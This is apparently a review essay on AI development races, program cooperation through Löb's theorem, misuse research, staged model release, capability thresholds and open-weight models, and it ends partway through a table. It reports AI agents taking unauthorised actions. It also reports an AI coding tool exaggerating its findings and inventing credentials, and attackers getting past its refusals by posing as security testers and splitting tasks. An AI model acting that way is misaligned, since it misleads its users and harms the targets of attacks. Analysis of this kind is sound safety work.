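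One project in the opening part is to find out how far ahead of its competitors the leading team in a software field usually is, and how often the lead changes. The results would have been useful evidence about the size of the lead that the single-project argument depends on. The middle part includes the questions of whether people will invest less in computer security than is best for society and, immediately afterward, what externalities people can foresee "in AI safety generally". Other questions there are whether artificial agents can make more effective commitments than humans, and what proofs about their own source code they might be able to offer. The part on safety proposes a model of why nobody builds secure computer systems, even though people can.

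The workshop named at least two of the gaps but did not get far with them. AI Impacts marked some projects as concrete, meaning they were more likely to have specific questions and feasible methods, but it did not mark the questions about externalities and commitments. The question on safety externalities is a single line and does not mention the race model that Bostrom had described a few months before.

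### How a race makes the leader unsafe

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how well it would do in the race with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

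A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who succeeds when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leading team is ahead of the next one by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind it can accept defeat. The leader's system then works with probability s, and the losing team gets s(1 − e). Alternatively, the team behind can cut its own safety until it wins. Because of the leader's advantage, it must go just below s − d, and its system then works with about that probability. It will accept defeat as long as

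s(1 − e) ≥ s − d,

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford, since it gains nothing from a disaster. It therefore goes up to this limit, or to 1 if the limit is higher:

leader's safety = min(1, d/e).

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) also use in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

With a lead of d = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40 per cent. A fully safe leader would lose at this level of enmity, because the team behind could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets from defeat. But when the leader lowers its safety to 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the team behind, so it no longer gains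 by cutting its own safety further. Once enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe.

In each case the leader wins, and it would have chosen total safety if it had been alone. All of the danger comes from the possibility that a rival will overtake it. Enmity matters so much because it measures what the rival would gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects, and Bova and colleagues later showed that a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits would have the same effect.

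### More rivals and more information

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team a random capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. With n teams, the best team leads the next by μ/(n + 1) on average. If μ = 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. In a larger field, a rival is more likely to be close behind, so the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead.

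More teams are also dangerous when nobody knows any capabilities, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also raises the chance of a disaster by ε, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

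s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

again with a maximum of 1. In a crowded race, a team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, while the benefit of cutting stays the same.

The table below shows the chance of a disaster when μ = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
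| **Nobody knows any capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **Everyone knows everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand. Such a team cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would put it in front, and it may be adding risk to a race it was going to win. A team that knows it is just behind also knows exactly how much to cut, and the leader has to respond to that threat. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. Competitors may find that they are far apart and can relax, or that they are close, in which case they take more risks.

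Armstrong and colleagues claim in their summary that the danger rises as teams know more about each other, but this doesn't always hold in their formulas. With e = 0.5, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. Extra teams can even reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

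Economists have since found other ways in which the number and size of competitors matter. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that each developer generally races harder when there are more developers, and also applies its model to the White House accord of September 2026.

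### What happened when people played

The teams in the 2013 model are perfectly rational. In 2019 and 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues published evolutionary models in which each firm follows a simple strategy, such as always developing safely, and is more likely to switch to a rival's strategy if the rival earns more. According to Bova and colleagues, firms in these models often ignore safety norms unless a policy gives them a reason not to. The race to the bottom therefore does not depend on perfect rationality, at least among simulated firms.

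Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 338 participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, whereas Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two companies shared them if they were tied.

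After the race, a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, and unsafe play made this more likely. If a third of its choices had been Unsafe, for example, its chance of a setback was a third of a maximum that the researchers had set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered the prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, but they found practically no difference. They also predicted that people who liked risk in a separate task would choose Unsafe more often, and the results did not support that either.

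The payoffs may explain part of the first failure. If both companies play safely for nine rounds, each gets 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one chooses Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points unless it suffers a setback. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90 per cent, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10 per cent chance, so the company can expect about 99 points. One unsafe choice is therefore very attractive in both treatments.

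The result in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses of 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9 for a player who was level and had just played safely. The evidence on race position was weaker. After a round in which both had played safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent (p = 0.048). Without the player's first-round choice in the calculation, the estimate was about 21 per cent and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

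The pattern also depended on what the player had just done. If a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients imply a slight opposite tendency, with players further ahead choosing Unsafe more often. The title "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore bold for this evidence.

Another difficulty is that Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour of lagging players to a fear of falling behind, when the rules could explain it more simply. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe without risk and collect the higher payment. A losing team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues does not have this protection, because a disaster hurts everyone.

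The researchers also built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. The model reproduced the broad pattern across the three levels of risk, but its best fit required a lot of noise. With the best-fitting settings, when two players compare results, a strategy that earns 50 points more than the other has only a 62 per cent chance of replacing it, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random.

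In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to their opponents and to their position. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race, and changing the required answer format could change a model's choices. This makes language models poor substitutes for human players, and even poorer ones for companies.

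### Watching a rival slow down

The 2013 model gives each team one choice, so a team cannot slow down, wait for its rival to notice, and speed up again if the rival takes advantage. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow some of this.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development by the leading firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm compares how fast its profits would grow if it alone continued with the risk of disaster over the same period. If continuing alone would raise its profits by 4 per cent a month and the risk is 3 per cent a month, a firm continues. Once the risk passes 4 per cent, it would like to stop, provided its rival does not continue alone.

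If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. Both may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

This result differs from the earlier finding that ignorance is safest because the two concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they can work out how much safety they must cut to win. Fudenberg and Koh instead let each firm see what its rival is doing, which allows it to reciprocate. But when trust is moderate, somewhat faster news may backfire by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

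*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume. A firm's top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower speed g. Danger begins only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means they advance together at speed g.

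If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk from racing is lower than this, both prefer to race, and pacing cannot last. If one firm slows down while its rival races regardless, it loses more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. Racing therefore remains its best reply until the risk exceeds (1 − g)α.

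With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. In one of their examples the risk is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead races too, because it gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

This middle range differs from the two-developer table, where cutting safety benefited a developer whatever the other did. Here it benefits a firm only if its rival does it too, so the firms need assurance that neither will cut safety more than they need a penalty for doing so. They also need to see each other's progress soon enough to respond. If firms keep new systems secret before release, pacing can last only while that delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before anyone responds.

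None of this shows that actual developers will behave this way. Nobody has measured enmity between companies, or how much speed a developer gains by skipping a given test. The 2013 model also assumes that safety always slows developers down, although customers may refuse to buy an unreliable product. It leaves out regulators, employees who resign, and partial disasters that frighten everyone into being careful. The participants in the experiment chose for themselves in a short game, whereas a company's decisions pass through managers, engineers and lawyers. Such models are useful for showing that a danger can arise even when nobody wants it, and for finding which assumptions it depends on.

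They also assume that a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that the United States might provoke a race by acting as if there were one. Bova and colleagues mostly avoided the word "race" for a similar reason.

### Programs that read each other's code

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can cooperate if each sees quickly enough what the other does. Two programs could do better by examining each other's decisions before either acts. Barasz and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that receives the other's source code, then chooses once whether to cooperate.

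Other researchers had already found a simple solution, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the two-developer table, where cooperating means being careful, two CliqueBots would get 5 each, and no opponent could take advantage of either. But a single extra space in one program's code would make both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, each will simulate the other forever.

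FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the rules of proof are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. The outcome is harder to work out when two FairBots meet. Each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and it seems that both might find none and defect.

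They cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Now let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and when the opponent is also FairBot, that is a proof of P. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. This follows from the code alone, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

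A short argument supports the theorem. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if there is a proof of L, then P". If L has a proof, the system can prove both L and the fact that L has a proof, and from these it can prove P. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is what L states, so the system has proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

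The two programs need not be copies of each other. Let A mean that the first program cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. If A is provable, B is true, and if B is provable, A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that "A and B" is provable, so both programs cooperate. The programs can be written in different languages and, under certain conditions, can even use different systems of logic.

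FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, so in the two-developer table it gets 5 when it could have had 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. This change benefits only PrudentBot's owner, since the unconditional cooperator's payoff falls from 5 to 0.

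A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues remarked that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length would solve this problem. Andrew Critch, another co-author of MIRI's second agenda, worked out such a version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His FairBot stops after a search of size k. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects, but Critch proved that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, a computer has since checked a proof of this kind of cooperation.

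The theorem assumes readable code, which is a strong assumption. An owner could show one program and run another, so somebody would have to verify which one is running. Modern AI systems also consist largely of learned numbers, and engineers can rarely prove much about how such systems will behave. Later work on commitment as a cooperative capability would have to address this gap between the theorem and anything two companies could deploy.

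MIRI treated this work as decision theory, and Barasz and colleagues indicate why. They compare their game to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice and, depending on the prediction, has already put money in a box or left it empty. In both, another party's behaviour depends on what you will do, although your action does not cause it. They credit the idea to philosophers who had proposed new theories of rational choice for that problem. Soares and Fallenstein, who were writing about the choices of a single agent, treated two programs reading each other's code as a clean test of such a theory.

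But the same mathematics also describes a game between the programs' owners. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had pointed out that when two people each choose a program to play for them, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to submit CliqueBot. This reading raises the questions of who checks the code, what happens to a person whose program is too trusting, and whether everyone could agree on a fair program in advance. Such questions would have fit the list of multipolar problems on which AI Impacts put its question about source code.

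## Misuse becomes a research subject, from 2018

By 2016 researchers had a mathematical theory of races and of programs that bargain with each other, but nothing comparable for misuse. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered misuse in one line and a footnote. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018. The report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier, where AI safety specialists met specialists in drones, computer security and counterterrorism.

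Brundage and colleagues cited the early agendas as work on unintended harm and chose to study intentional harm instead. They considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They also left out mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, citing the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. They called these threats real and urgent but beyond their scope. Misuse therefore got its own literature, while races were again set aside, this time explicitly.

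### Three domains and three changes

The report sorts attacks by whether they threaten digital, physical or political security. Digital attacks include automated hacking and messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Physical attacks use drones and other machines, and political attacks use surveillance, propaganda and faked video. Brundage and colleagues found the political threats most worrying in authoritarian states, but thought that democracies might also find it harder to keep public debate truthful.

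"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) includes a physical security scenario about an office-cleaning robot, the running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues (2016). An attacker buys the same model of robot that a ministry uses and slips it in among the ministry's own. It cleans alongside the others until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. The robot does exactly what the attacker wants, so research on the five concrete problems would not have protected the minister.

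Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change threats in three ways. First, existing threats would expand, because a system that does skilled work cheaply allows more people to attack, more often, and makes more victims worth attacking. Email fraud, for example, works better when the message is written for one particular person, but the swindler has to research the victim first. If this research costs 40 dollars in labour and one message in fifty succeeds, a victim is worth the trouble only if there are more than 40 × 50 = 2,000 dollars to steal. If a program does the same research for ten cents, the threshold falls to 5 dollars, and almost everybody becomes a target.

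New threats would also appear. AI systems might convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, which most people cannot do, and steer every drone in a swarm too large for any team of people to control. Defenders who use AI expose themselves to new attacks, such as a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads.

Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely aimed, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. This claim adds the least, since cheap tailored messages already make fraud more effective and better aimed. The point about tracing is more distinct. An assassin who sends a machine does not have to be there or look at the victim, so people who would never have used a handgun might be willing to attack. Brundage and colleagues did not decide whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long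 run, because the same technology improves spam filters and police work.

### Recommendations, and a first test

The report makes four general recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. More kinds of people should join the discussion. This advice is based on the idea of dual use, which means that the same work can serve good and bad ends. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help someone repair them or break in.

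They were more tentative about publication. Machine-learning researchers usually published their results, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should undergo a risk assessment first, whether a company might let customers use a system without access to its inner workings, and whether researchers might share sensitive results only with organisations they trust. They also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy.

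A year later OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice. Its new language model, GPT-2, had learned to predict the next word in a text and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short opening. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. Amodei, Brundage and Jack Clark, who had all co-written the 2018 report, helped write the announcement.

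OpenAI then released four versions over nine months. The first had 124 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the later ones had 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion at the end (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of disinformation, and four outside research groups studied the larger models, including one at Cornell University that looked at how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the August model could still change its plan to release the largest one.

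Solaiman and colleagues found people who talked about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that they had written any code to do it. Most of these people understood little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by May. However, a government or a sophisticated criminal group would be unlikely to plan on a public forum, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not monitor such groups well.

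The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Mark Riedl, in a post reproduced by Packt Hub, complained that withholding the model inflated its importance and stopped others from replicating the work. EFF, one of whose staff had co-written the 2018 report, objected that OpenAI had shown the model to journalists but had published only a list of risks, not a rigorous assessment. It also rejected the company's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program keeps quiet until its maker has repaired it. No maker can fix the public's willingness to believe a fake article in the same way.

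Zhang (2019) made a more general argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguishing destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout. But people who know how easy it is to alter a photograph are harder to fool with one. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should publish the model, if necessary after a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, pointed out that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

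Zhang's argument works better for photographs than for fraud. A pensioner may know that programs can write letters and still be unable to tell which letter from her bank is real. But he was right that others would soon catch up. Before the nine months ended, students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce its work and that it only hoped to gain time. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm, because the absence of visible misuse is consistent with both a well-judged precaution and an unnecessary one.

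OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes GPT-2's release as an example of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, disagreed. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that no such expectation had motivated the decision, and that he feared the company now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account of the motive. It justifies the delay with spam, fake news and impersonation, and does not mention a sudden leap.

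### Why a well-behaved system can still help an attacker

A program that follows its user's instructions can help spies as well as swindlers. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group had used its programming tool Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

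The attackers had pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. But Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Developers try to train such faults out of their models for the sake of honest customers, but if Anthropic had already succeeded, the spies' work would have been easier too.

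Some security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders or check who they were. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. The attackers had also relied largely on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can obtain. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate and depends on how one counts work. The campaign is therefore decent evidence that skilled attackers use AI for much of their routine work, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI let them do something they could not have done before.

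Misuse and alignment overlap in one important respect, because developers use many examples of harmful requests to train a model to decline them. A "jailbreak" phrases or disguises a request so that the model complies anyway. It often works because the disguised request differs from the training examples, which makes it a case of the distributional shift that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016.

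OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different disguises for a request, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a developer would not want to rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including separate programs that scan for abuse and stricter rules for suspicious accounts.

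OpenAI names two ways such a model could cause serious harm. A malicious person may use it, or the model may take unauthorised actions on its own, as some of the company's agents had done in July. Training a model to respect restrictions helps with both. But a model that refuses its user is no longer simply "aligned with the interests of the operators", the phrase Taylor and colleagues used in 2016. It protects third parties from its user, and somebody has to decide when it should do so.

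That decision is hard to make from the request alone, because a defender and an attacker may both ask where a program is weak. Developers therefore also try to establish who is asking, and the espionage group succeeded by lying about who it was.

### Capability thresholds

Developers have since written misuse into formal policies, which spread from one company to another. These policies center on capability thresholds. For each threshold, the developer describes a dangerous ability before it has a system with that ability, and states the precautions it will take when a system reaches it. This leaves the developer less room to decide, shortly before a profitable launch, that the danger is acceptable after all.

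Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for computer security if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach it. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unknown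 flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser.

Although Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI still released it, on 3 September according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its safeguards, then judged that they reduced the risk enough. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to other defenders later. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had asked whether a company could do something close to this, offering a system widely while keeping its dangerous uses under central control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to computer security.

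Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In Claude Opus 5's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It had reached the same conclusion about the more specialised Mythos 5 in June 2026, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

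ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that an earlier wording of the CB-2 threshold concerned assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model that gives capable teams significant help seems closer to the older threshold than to the newer one, so the wording may matter for a borderline case such as Mythos 5.

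Outsiders also find the verdict hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the next model, which Anthropic again placed below CB-2. The reviewers noted that the assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, and found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. Both companies decide for themselves whether a model they want to sell has crossed the threshold.

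### A laboratory trial with novices

Models do very well on written biology tests, but a person who gets good answers from them may still fail in the lab. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their design in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

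The main comparison found no significant difference: 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group (p = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but chance could explain this too (p = 0.059). An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling.

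The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. Only four or five people in each group completed the central tasks, so the researchers could have detected only a very large effect on that measure, and the result is poor evidence that the models gave no help. The models in use in late 2026 are also more than a year newer. Because the participants were novices, the trial did not measure how much AI helps trained scientists, whose work Anthropic's higher threshold covers.

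### When a comparable model is free to download

A developer can train refusals, check accounts and restrict access only while it controls the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the system on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. They can also train it further until it stops refusing. Some models become available without the developer's consent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and that the parameters leaked 12 days later.

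Open models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an analysis from October 2026, found that the best open model in cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities, the lag had averaged four months since January. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost half.

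If the cyber lag stays the same, an open model with Astra's abilities would appear around March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, since open-model developers might fall behind or decide not to publish such a dangerous system. Computing also gets cheaper. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected that limits on the spread of AI code would not be enough, because some people would ignore them and determined attackers could steal what they wanted. They thought such limits could still reduce the risk from less capable attackers if defenders made their systems more secure in the meantime. Restricted access to Astra similarly gives defenders perhaps half a year to find and repair flaws with the model before everyone else has something comparable. A hospital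 that doesn't install the repairs in that time will be as exposed as before. OpenAI cannot extend the period by improving its own safeguards, because the length depends on what other developers publish.

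## Safety standards shared between developers, from 2018

In April 2018, two months after the misuse report came out, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that covered the subject the report had set aside. OpenAI feared that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

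In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leading developer takes risks because a rival might overtake it. The clause addressed this cause, since a developer has no reason to take those risks if its rival would rather help than overtake it. But the clause bound only OpenAI, which would decide whether another project was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI. Nobody else could check that decision, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise, so it would have been unwise for a rival to slow down because of it. In the same Charter, OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This gave OpenAI a reason to race until the clause applied.

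OpenAI restated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, presenting it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to give itself the right incentives. But in April 2026 the company published new principles without the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

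### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all at OpenAI, made the general case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a year after the Charter. They argued that companies ordinarily make safe products because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines, but they expected all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. And a company can lose no more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost far more.

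Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. AI developers did not yet face the same pressure, which left them more vulnerable to a development race.

Cooperation here means that developers keep investing an acceptable amount in safety. They can still compete over everything else. Askell and colleagues also admitted that the race might be weaker than they assumed, because companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneer and often do better.

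They wrote down when cooperation pays. Let p be the chance that developer B is careful. Developer A gets a if both are careful, b if only A is careful, c if only A cuts safety, and d if both cut it. A should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

In the two-developer table from the opening section, a = 5, b = 0, c = 6 and d = 1. The left side is therefore 5p and the right side is 5p + 1, so A gains a point by cutting, whatever the value of p. Askell and colleagues named five factors that favour cooperation. The table below changes one factor at a time, and changes those that are payoffs by 2 points.

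| Factor | Change | A does better by being careful if |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | p rises | never |
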